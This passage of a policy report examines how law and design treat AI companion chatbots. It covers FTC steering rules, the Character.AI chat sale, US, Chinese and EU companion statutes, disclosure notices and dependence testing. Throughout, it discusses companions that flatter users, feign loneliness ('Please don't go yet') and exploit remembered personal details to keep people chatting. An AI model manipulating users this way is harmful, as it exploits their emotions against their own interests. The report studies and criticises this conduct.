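Garcia's case won't resolve the question, because Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company, agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several other cases. Mills counts settlements in five cases. The parents of the 16-year-old who used ChatGPT have made similar defective-design claims against OpenAI.

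Product liability would do little for the man in any case, because lost evenings wouldn't qualify as harm in either the US or the EU. US courts usually require physical injury or damage to property. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is broader and covers software and medically recognized harm to mental health. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

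A draft policy that the FTC (2026) issued in July raises the free-speech question more directly. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the draft treats "steering" a model away from a correct answer without telling users as possible deception, on the grounds that AI companies have led people to expect the best answer their systems can give. The FTC's examples concern undisclosed ideological aims. Inside Privacy (2026) traces the draft to an executive order that directed the agency to address changes companies make to model outputs because of state laws.

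The same reasoning could apply if a company secretly tunes its assistant to flatter people so that they keep coming back, because it is also steering answers toward a goal they don't expect. The theory fits sycophancy in ChatGPT fairly well but the captain poorly, because nobody sold her to the man as a source of accurate answers. A company could also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, though labels made little difference in the e-book experiment.

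Critics argue that the draft violates the First Amendment. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares steering to editing. It cites the Supreme Court's decisions in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gave video games full protection as speech, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a platform's choices about what to present as protected editorial judgment. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the FTC would have to decide which outputs are accurate enough, and that the agency has no authority to override state AI laws in this way.

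The free-speech objection has some force for companions too. A video game character may beg the player not to quit, and after *Brown* a government would struggle to forbid it. But even a strong critic, Keith Fentonmiller, writing in Techdirt, agrees that free speech doesn't protect false claims made to sell a product. He accepts that the FTC was right to act against a company that promoted its chatbot as comparable to a human lawyer. The captain's plea is harder to classify because it is a line of fiction, but also part of a sales effort if she makes it when the man tries to cancel.

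### The sale of Character.AI users' chats

The bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker has tested how far general law protects what people tell a companion. Two days after the company filed on October 12, 2026, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia warned the court that any sale would have to meet nine conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, names several of them:

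- effective age checks
- the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors and lawyers
- no training of models on chats beyond what users agreed to
- advertising opt-outs that apply to a person's whole account

Character.AI had already restricted minors' access to some features. But the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) records the states' concern that these restrictions were voluntary and that a new owner could reverse them.

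US bankruptcy law bars a bankrupt company from selling personal data against its own privacy policy unless the court first appoints a privacy ombudsman to advise it and then approves the sale. Congress added this rule in response to Toysmart, an online toy shop that tried in 2000 to sell a customer list it had promised never to share, prompting the FTC to sue. The rule does little to help users if the policy already permits a transfer, as Character.AI's maker argues its policy does. The states and the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an ombudsman anyway. On October 30 the judge declined to require one but encouraged the company to consider it.

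Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the standard sale contract the company then offered bidders included none of the nine conditions. On November 14 the company chose an initial bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered $10 million in cash. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the bidder had been incorporated the day before and that the company had asked the court to keep its financial backer's name confidential.

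Character.ai's proposed sale put no privacy limits on the buyer. It depended on a court order to transfer the chats without asking users for consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The data also included internal risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Oregon's justice department added that the buyer wouldn't have to honor requests to delete data (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

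By late November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who formally objected. They argued that state law bars the sale of users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and chats users wrote as minors. At a minimum, they wanted the court to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data from any sale.

Others also questioned the sale of the AI models. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) describes a letter to the judge in which the Consumer Federation of America said that users' chats are built into the models. The letter cited precedents for making companies delete models based on improperly obtained data. Jones made a related argument for pausing the sale until the court knew how the company had obtained its data.

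At the auction in early December, the same bidder won the app with a package worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The News International identifies the bidder's backer as Octave Fund I, an investment fund. Disney won a separate $20 million license to some of the company's technology, but the license doesn't cover the app or the chat histories.

The final terms meet part of the states' minimum demand by excluding under-18 accounts and their data. The exclusion may miss some children. The count of 2.1 million minors' accounts relies on the ages people declared at sign-up, and the states believe that the company has recorded other children as adults. Adults' chats, including those with characters posing as therapists, would still go to the buyer.

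As of December 5, 2026, the court had not approved the sale. If the judge approves it at the hearing on December 7 and 8, the company expects to complete it around December 31. He could add conditions, or the buyer could accept some to end the dispute. In a similar case in 2025, states sued over the sale of customers' DNA data after the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, and the court approved a buyer that had promised to honor the existing privacy policy.

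Even a good result for the states wouldn't show that general consumer law is enough, because their objection, which Hong quotes, also relies on companion laws. The states argue that these laws bar anyone from taking over the platform without keeping certain safeguards.

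## What do laws written for companion chatbots add?

Under general consumer law, a regulator has to show that a message misled or injured someone, or distorted a choice, to act against a line like the ship's captain's "Please don't go yet. I get so lonely when you leave." A companion law can forbid chatbots to write such messages without that proof. New York will do so for users under 18 from January 1, 2027. Most other companion laws are milder and require companies to tell people that they are talking to software and to respond when someone seems suicidal.

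### The first two statutes

New York passed its first companion law as part of a much larger bill. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) records the bill as enacted on May 9, 2025. The law took effect that November. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalize later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

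A company that offers such a system in New York must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. It must also tell every user, adult or child, that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out that the statute doesn't define when one interaction ends and the next begins. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, penalties can reach $15,000 a day.

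California's SB 243 followed on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and are "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions," as quoted in *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026). Adults must get a notice only if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Users the company knows are minors must also get a reminder every three hours to take a break. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* notes that California, unlike New York, lets people sue the company themselves.

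Neither statute would stop the captain's plea. Her maker could display the notice, link to a crisis line and let her go on begging.

### Twelve states by September 2026

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve states had passed by then. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

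All twelve laws require disclosure and a crisis protocol, though the details differ. Oregon requires companies to use clinical best practices when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after seeing crisis resources. Washington requires companies to prevent a chatbot from telling any user that it is human, while several other states require this only for minors.

Every state with a companion chatbot law, except New York and Rhode Island, has further protections for minors. Most of these laws require "reasonable measures" to block sexual content and prevent emotional manipulation or rewards for heavy use. A company can defend itself by showing that it tested its chatbot and installed sensible filters, even if the filters missed something.

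Connecticut's law forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including, with narrow exceptions, offering mental health services. Good filters may be a weaker defense under this law, because a determined 15-year-old can probably get most general-purpose assistants to act as a therapist, and a regulator could argue that any company should foresee this. Read strictly, the law would keep minors away from nearly every capable chatbot. A court might avoid that result by considering only what a child is likely to encounter in ordinary use.

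### New York's ban on simulated relationships

New York's second law goes much further than its first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law firm Fox Rothschild describes it as the first outright state ban on certain companion features for minors.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Some concern content that hardly anyone defends showing to children, such as encouragement of suicide or sexually explicit material. Others describe what companions normally do. With minors, a chatbot may not:

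- suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- give personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- bring up the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what they wrote
- use health or personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session

The captain's plea breaks at least three of these rules, because she claims to be lonely, implies a relationship and makes an emotional appeal. The attorney general wouldn't have to prove that a child believed her, stayed longer or came to any harm. The rules were probably written with pleas like hers in mind. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness to make young users feel guilty about leaving.

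The law also affects adults, because a company must verify that a user is an adult before offering these features, and the user's word isn't enough. The man would have to prove his age before the captain could tell him she was lonely. After that, she could plead with him all night, because the law doesn't protect verified adults from these features.

The definition applies to features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. In an analysis cited by Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, asks whether one unexpected reply could make a company liable. If 100,000 minors each receive 20 replies a day from a chatbot that flatters them in one reply out of 1,000, they receive 2,000 flattering replies a day in total. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, so the maximum would be $50 million a day if a court counted each flattering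 reply. A court is unlikely to go that far, but companies would struggle to comply using current models, since even the best model in the EUDAIMONIA tests sometimes broke similar rules.

California took a different approach in September 2026 with a second law, SB 1119, which requires companies to assess the risks to children, show what they did about them and submit to an independent audit. Brinsa prefers New York's approach because a written policy against flattery reveals little about what a chatbot told a particular child. But California's approach makes it easier for a careful company to know that it has complied.

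### China and the European Union

China's rules for companion chatbots took effect on July 15, 2026, and protect adults as well as children. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), they cover services offering "sustained emotional interaction", but not task-oriented ones such as customer service, work assistance and education. Companies must show a reminder to people who have used a companion for more than two hours without a break, show a pop-up when someone shows signs of dependence, and intervene when someone is in extreme distress. They may share users' chats with third parties only with consent or when another law requires it.

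A Chinese newspaper report by 郭 (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, lists what the rules forbid. Companies may not excessively please users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. They also may not emotionally manipulate people into unreasonable decisions that harm their own interests. The rules also ban content that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the socialist system, which extends state censorship to private conversations.

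China's law comes closest of these to protecting the man. But its clause on dependence seems to treat damaged relationships as part of the offense. If so, making him lose a single half hour wouldn't violate it.

The EU's version is still a proposal. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on September 17, 2026, is mainly about children's access to social media, but Article 14 covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. Roeingh (2026) reports in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that companies would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies." By default, a chatbot couldn't reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations except for safety. Companies would also have to assess risks before release and, unless they are very small, keep monitoring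 afterward.

Children under 13 could use these chatbots only through parental controls. The proposal's rule for social media is stricter and would generally bar children under 13 from having accounts. According to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, its members had also called for a stricter rule for AI companions, with a minimum age of 16 unless parents agree to earlier use.

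Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions the reliance on parents. In a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds and 1,138 parents, 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. Parents put the figure at 26%. Only 32% of parents felt well enough supported to help their children with generative AI.

### Which products do the definitions reach?

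Three hypothetical products show how much a law's coverage depends on its definition of a companion chatbot. The first is a romance app that sells a virtual girlfriend. The second is a general-purpose assistant that a woman talks to about her marriage every evening. The third is a blacksmith character in a fantasy game that uses a language model to chat with players about swords and the village.

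| Law | Romance app | Assistant used as a confidant | Game blacksmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Covered | Disputed, because the company can argue that it didn't design the assistant to simulate a relationship | Probably not covered |
| California SB 243 | Covered | Probably covered if it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Excluded if he can talk only about the game |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska | Covered | Covered | Usually excluded as a limited game feature |
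| New York, 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| China | Covered | Unclear, because the same product also does excluded work | Covered only if he offers sustained emotional interaction |
| EU proposal | Covered if minors can use it | Covered if minors can use it | Covered if he meets either definition of a chatbot |

An assistant is harder to classify than a romance app because a definition can depend on what a company designed the product to do, what the product is able to do, or how someone uses it. New York's 2025 law starts with design. California's depends more on ability, which makes it harder for a company to avoid coverage by calling its product a productivity tool. The five states with broader definitions avoid most of this problem by covering any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", in the wording that Tobey and colleagues quote, and then listing exceptions.

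The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating AI companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint," because the risks come from the underlying technology and design. Virginia's legislature requested the study after two bills on companion chatbots and minors failed, according to Hendrix's *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (2026). Surveys give the conclusion some support, since many people who confide in a chatbot use a general-purpose assistant.

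Companies have an interest in narrower definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that tech companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

But a broad definition can cover harmless products. New York's 2026 law covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses." It exempts customer service tools, business-internal tools, and research or technical aids that can't discuss anything else, but not games. It forbids, among other things, suggesting that the chatbot is a "fictional individual or character" who is human or alive. If an AI blacksmith in a game says "I'm hungry" to a 16-year-old, the game seems to break the law. The studio could avoid this by writing the blacksmith's lines in advance, since the law covers only generative systems.

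### What would count as "likely to create emotional dependencies"?

Under Article 14, a company would have to judge before release whether the way its chatbot simulates relationships is likely to make children dependent. Roeingh accepts that a child may return to a companion and find comfort in it without obvious harm. He sees a gray area when the chatbot acts upset that the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people.

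A company can test some of this in an afternoon. It could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' simulated goodbyes with an invented 12-year-old as the user, and add other situations, such as a child who says she has been invited to a party. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, but they measure the chatbot's conduct, not the user's dependence, so a companion could pass them all and still become the only one a lonely child talks to.

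Researchers would have to follow children for weeks or months to measure dependence itself. They could ask whether a child has tried to cut down and failed, or sees friends less than before, and compare the answers with those of children using a more neutral version. When Kirk and colleagues did something similar with adults, about one extra person in 23 showed a possible early sign of dependence on a warm chatbot. A regulator would still have to decide whether one in 23 makes dependence "likely", because it doesn't in everyday speech, but few people would accept that risk in a toy.

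Trials with children also raise an ethical problem, because they would expose some children to a design that the researchers suspect is harmful. In practice, a company would probably test the chatbot's conduct before release and look for signs of dependence afterward. But the proposal exempts very small companies from monitoring after release, and such a company can build a companion on someone else's model, so dependence among its users could go undetected.

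Age also complicates the test. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, so an average for all minors could hide harm to the youngest. He also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training is one source of agreeable, relationship-like behavior.

### The dispute over memory

New York and the Commission both want to limit what a chatbot remembers about a child. The Commission's reason, as Roeingh summarizes it, is that memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. Memory can also make a companion seem to know the child, as when it recalls yesterday's argument.

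The same memory can help a chatbot recognize danger. If a girl mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and writes on Tuesday that she has given away her guitar, the second message is alarming only to someone who knows about the first. The EU proposal has a safety exception that allows for this, but New York's law does not. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot might break the law by using the earlier message to warn the child.

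New York restricts only how companies use information, so they can still store it. It also leaves the crisis protocols of the state's first law in place, so a chatbot must still respond to what the girl writes on Tuesday.

The evidence that a chatbot's memory creates attachment is weaker than lawmakers seem to assume. Memory didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot in the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, but it did make people in an earlier trial more likely to see theirs as a friend. The participants in both studies were adults, and none had used the chatbot for as long as a year.

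A better argument for the limits is that memory can make a model more sycophantic, as Jain and colleagues found, and lets the captain use the man's divorce against him. A rule that keeps personal notes away from the model would prevent that kind of targeting even if it did nothing about attachment.

One compromise would be to store safety notes separately. A program could check for warning signs across several days and alert the crisis system, without giving the notes to the model that plays the companion. Someone would have to decide what the notes should include. Suicidal thoughts clearly belong there and an allergy probably does, but loneliness could be either a warning sign or a sales opportunity. Keeping a file of children's worst moments is also dangerous, since a bankrupt company may try to sell it, as Character.AI's maker did with its risk scores.

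### Do "this is an AI" notices work?

Notices can prevent one harm, which is mistaking software for a person. A notice would have greatly helped the customers of JDI Dating, who paid to answer messages from invented singles. But most people who use a companion chatbot already know it is software.

Frei and Sparzynski (2025) argue in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions* that telling users a companion is artificial often misses the problem, because people attribute feelings to software even when they know better, as Weizenbaum's secretary seems to have done with ELIZA. They also cite research suggesting that knowing a chatbot is artificial can make people, especially socially anxious ones, trust it more and tell it more. That isn't always bad, since a teenager may find it easier to mention self-harm to a chatbot that can't gossip. But if lawmakers want notices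 to create distance between users and chatbots, the notices may have the opposite effect.

Experiments on related questions mostly support this. In the loneliness experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who knew they were talking to a chatbot still got about two-thirds as much relief as people who thought it was a person. Labels also had little effect in the e-book experiment. No experiment seems to have tested a notice repeated every three hours over weeks of use.

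The timing of these reminders is a weakness. Participants in the ChatGPT trial who used the expressive voice averaged about six minutes a day, far too little to trigger a three-hour reminder. China's two-hour limit would reach somewhat more people, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour and fifty minutes every night would still never see a reminder.

A warning's content and timing may matter more than how often it is repeated. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, warnings that appeared alongside a manipulative reply and identified the tactic made people less likely to follow the chatbot's steering. "I am an AI" doesn't identify a tactic. China's pop-ups are closer to the experiment's warnings because signs of dependence trigger them, though a company must monitor its users' emotions to know when to show one. Frei and Sparzynski also discuss a North Carolina bill that would make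 companions explain that they don't experience emotions such as love. That explanation would at least contradict what the captain says, although the man presumably knows it already.

### Objections and replies

Critics of these laws object most often to age checks. To protect minors, a company has to find out who is an adult, which can mean asking everyone for an identity document or a face scan. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes that parents instead mark a device as a child's when they set it up, so that apps could read the mark without collecting anything else. To limit the intrusion, New York's law requires companies to offer more than one method, at least one of which avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the information right after the check.

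Ambrose's proposal is better for privacy, but it protects only children whose parents use it, and the French survey suggests that many parents don't know how often their children use chatbots. The man also has a particular reason to dislike age checks, because proving his identity could link his name to things he has told only the chatbot.

A second complaint is the growing number of state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. A company can deal with some of the differences by following the strictest rule everywhere, but this gives New York a good deal of power over what teenagers in Ohio can use. The laws also require different kinds of proof, so a company may satisfy one state with records of its precautions but still need to show another that its replies contain nothing forbidden.

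Sepe (2026), writing for a technology trade group in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, goes further and argues that New York's new law conflicts with the state's first one. The two laws are in some tension, since the first uses unprompted emotional questions to define a companion and the new one forbids them with minors. But a company can obey both by not asking minors such questions.

Congress could replace the patchwork with a single standard, but none of its bills appears to have become law. Senator Jon Husted introduced the CHAT Act in September 2025 to protect minors from sexual content and other harm from AI companions, as Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act* explains. Several others followed in 2026:

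- The CHATBOT Act would require children under 13 to use chatbots through a family account. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* adds that a separate Senate bill restricting chatbots for children left committee by 22 votes to 0.
- The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require safety by design, parental settings and independent audits, and would ban advertising targeted at children.
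- A bill from Husted and Andy Kim would forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. A federal law could also create problems. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to Congress deciding how parents supervise their children.

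The objection about useful tools is strongest against New York's 2026 law. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, a group whose members include Google and Meta, expects companies to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. A coding tool that refuses every other subject would be exempt, but students often use general assistants, which would not be. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" is encouragement or forbidden flattery. A good tutor might say it, and might also notice that a student seems discouraged before the student mentions it.

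Supporters can reply that a tutor doesn't need to claim feelings to teach, and that "That was a hard thing to say" would do just as well. The attorney general can also clarify the rules by regulation. This reply works for claims of emotion and friendship, but less well for the twelve-hour limit, which could prevent a tutor from remembering a student's dyslexia, or for the rule on personal opinions, which could prevent it from telling a 17-year-old which of two essay openings is better. Sepe would apply the law only to children under 13. That would spare older students these losses but exclude most of the teenagers whose deaths and lawsuits prompted the legislation.

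In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing that the state should first give its 2025 law time to work. Waiting would have produced some useful evidence, but only about notices and crisis protocols, because the 2025 law doesn't restrict simulated affection.

### Early signs of compliance

The clearest reported change in products comes from China. Around the time the rules took effect, the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced they were suspending their AI agent features. Xinhua mentions the suspensions in its report on the rules but gives no reason for them, so the timing is only suggestive. If the rules were the cause, the companies may have found it easier to remove the features than to make them comply, and users would have lost the benefits along with the risks.

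In the United States, Character.AI restricted minors' access to some features before most of these laws took effect, while it faced lawsuits and public pressure, so it is hard to credit any later improvement to a statute. New York has required its notices for a year, but no published study seems to have measured whether they changed how long people talk to companions or how attached they become.

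Starting in 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often their chatbots referred users to crisis services. These will be the state's first official figures on such referrals. A rise could mean that more users were in danger or that chatbots had become better at detecting danger, and the reports won't include whether anyone called.

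## What do product builders owe their users?

Most of the new US companion laws don't stop an AI companion playing a ship's captain from pleading with an adult user to stay when he wants to go to bed. The people who build the companion decide whether it does this, and their duties to the user have to come from somewhere other than those laws.

### Codes, standards and loyalty

Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, members should avoid harm, be honest and respect privacy. The 2018 edition adds that leaders should take care when they change or retire features that people depend on, and should help users move to an alternative. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but anyone can build a companion app without joining.

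IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has given more detailed guidance. IEEE (2024) issued a general standard, 7014, for systems that imitate empathy. In February, IEEE (2026) approved a follow-up, 7014.1, for products marketed as companions, personal AIs or assistants. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, the follow-up makes 29 recommendations, from first concept to decommissioning, and one of its themes is to "design for wellbeing, not time-on-app." It is voluntary, but the lab hopes that courts and regulators will cite it as evidence of what reasonable design looks like. Andrew McStay, who is part of the lab, chaired the working group.

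Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, bases a stronger duty on trust. Patients have to tell doctors intimate things, so doctors may not use what they learn against them. Balkin would treat companies that hold intimate data as "information fiduciaries." LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* explains that these companies would owe users loyalty, confidentiality and care. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog extend the duty to product design in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). This matters for companions because the captain can plead with the man without using any data about him.

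Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that a fiduciary duty to users would work. Many large US technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe loyalty to shareholders. If an AI companion's sad goodbyes raise revenue, a director who bans them for users' sake may seem to be failing the shareholders. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, recounts their conclusion that duties to users would give way whenever they seriously threatened the firm's value.

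A legal duty to users can be reconciled fairly well with a company's duties to its shareholders. Directors may not break the law to please shareholders, and investment firms already owe loyalty to clients while having owners. A voluntary duty is easier for shareholders to challenge, but Delaware courts give directors wide latitude in business decisions, so a board could probably defend a ban on pleading with users as good for the company's reputation.

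Khan and Pozen also worry that talk of loyalty encourages complacency about these companies' power. Lange (2026) centers his argument on that power in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*. A company can rewrite a companion overnight, and the user can't hold anyone in the conversation responsible. The man can complain to the captain that she has turned cold, but the company made the change.

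Lange compares the company to a financial firm that trains its advisers to win clients' deep personal trust. The firm can't then say that it never promised anything. He thinks a companion company owes more than a doctor in one respect, because a doctor meets patients who are already ill, whereas the company's own design creates the attachment. He derives three duties:

- Don't let the companion express commitments that the company won't stand behind.
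- Keep commercial interests away from decisions about changing the companion, for example through notice periods and independent review.
- Provide continuity, or help users move when the service ends.

Users know that a company runs the app, and the terms of service usually say that the app can change. Lange replies that the design encourages people to expect commitment anyway. His argument wouldn't apply if the man ran the captain on his own laptop, because no outside company could rewrite her.

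In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Arianna Manzini and colleagues ask when a relationship between a person and an AI assistant is appropriate. They start from the values of good human relationships: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. A relationship with an assistant can go wrong by harming users directly, limiting their personal development or exploiting their emotional dependence. It can also lead them to rely on the product in practical ways when its developer isn't adequately committed to their needs.

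*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) addresses the same question with a minimal standard that rules out bad relationships without defining the ideal one, because users reasonably disagree about what is ideal. On this view, the captain's makers needn't decide whether a man ought to have an AI companion, but they still need some view of what would limit his development, and he may disagree with it.

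### Building the captain's app

Suppose a small company wants to build the captain's app carefully. When the man signs up, the app could ask what he wants from the character and what he wants to protect, such as his bedtime or his Sunday call with his brother. It should ask early, because she may influence his later answers. It should also ask whether he wants her to be clingy, rather than make every character that way. And it should tell him plainly that the company may change her or shut her down.

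The memory settings should let the user read, correct and delete the captain's notes, and the app should ask before saving anything about his health or his divorce. Notes that he allows for conversation shouldn't be used for sales or retention tests. Forgetting can hurt people too. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, describe a heartbroken Replika user whose app asked for his name just after he had written that his wife was cheating on him. The captain's user should know about any limits to her memory before he confides in her.

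What the captain should say about her feelings is harder to settle. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, explains in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that the company wants ChatGPT to be warm without seeking emotional bonds or implying an inner life, so it avoids giving ChatGPT a fictional backstory, romantic interests or "fears" of death. The app can't follow that approach completely, because a ship's captain needs a backstory. It could let her mourn a lost ship but not claim that the man's absence hurts her. If he sincerely asks whether she missed him, she should tell him the truth. She also shouldn't promise to be there forever, since the app's maker can't promise that.

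An AI companion should accept a user's first goodbye. If the user chose a clingy character, it might sound sorry to see them go, but it shouldn't ask another question or hint at a secret. The product should send notifications only at times the user has picked.

The captain should never sell anything. The company should put offers on a separate screen, keep them away from moments of distress, and set prices that don't depend on how attached the user is. He should be able to cancel without talking to the captain. Charging by the message gives the company a reason to prolong every chat. A flat monthly fee removes that reason, though the company would still profit from keeping him subscribed.

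The company should plan for its closure from the day it opens, because a bankrupt firm has little money to help its users. The privacy policy should promise from the start not to transfer chats without fresh consent, since a bankruptcy court would take that promise into account. Deleting old chats automatically would leave less to sell. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes research by Jaime Banks in which some users of the companion app Soulmate tried to recreate their companions elsewhere after it shut down. Letting the man export his chats and the captain's character description would make that easier, and a few months' notice would give him time to decide whether to try.

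### Measuring success and testing for dependence

A company that measures only time spent will probably undo much of this work through its own retention tests. It also needs other measures it can use to block a feature, such as how often people leave the first time they say goodbye, whether those who asked for a bedtime keep to it, and whether users are glad a week later that they spent the time. The company should ask that last question by email, because a warm captain could get a good rating just by asking for it herself.

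Before release, testers can check the captain's conduct with simulated users, as a company might under the EU proposal. Some of these users need months of invented history, and dependence itself shows up only after release.

The company could randomly give some consenting adults a plainer version and compare the groups after three months. It would need roughly 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Kirk and colleagues found, a rise from about 20% to 24% in the share of people showing a possible early sign of dependence. Replika could easily recruit that many people, but perhaps a new app could not.

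Companies can also look for signs of overreliance in users' chats. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. They looked for 14 possible signs, such as deferring to the chatbot's judgment or finding it hard to stop. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but signs of harm appeared in only 10.5%. The most widespread of the 14 was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which on its own is weak evidence of risk. The study can't show how dependence develops, because at least half of the users whose conversations had usable dates donated less than a day's worth of chats.

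Open-weight models detected 12 of the 14 behaviors satisfactorily, but detection would be harder in real products, where dependence is rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Suppose 0.15% of a million users, or 1,500 people, really are dependent. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,425 dependent users and 9,985 others, so seven of every eight alerts would be mistaken.

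The response to an alert should therefore be mild. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding friction gradually. If someone keeps asking the chatbot what to do, it could first ask what they think. If the chatbot is becoming their only source of support, it could bring up other people. The researchers also warn that such monitoring can turn into surveillance, especially if a company reuses the results for personalization or engagement. This is a realistic worry, given the risk scores that Character.AI's maker put up for sale.

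### What companies promise and what they do

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published rules for how its models should behave, including a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." OpenAI decides which time is beneficial, so the promise is hard to check. The rules also cover only the model, not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules.

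In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing before a release. An updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 97% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies.

These are sizable improvements in the model's replies, but they don't show that fewer people became dependent. OpenAI also wrote the standard, and the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. One of OpenAI's model answers, to a user who prefers chatbots, gently encourages them to value other people too. It follows this with a question about what makes talking to ChatGPT easier, which is reasonable but also gives the user a reason to keep chatting.

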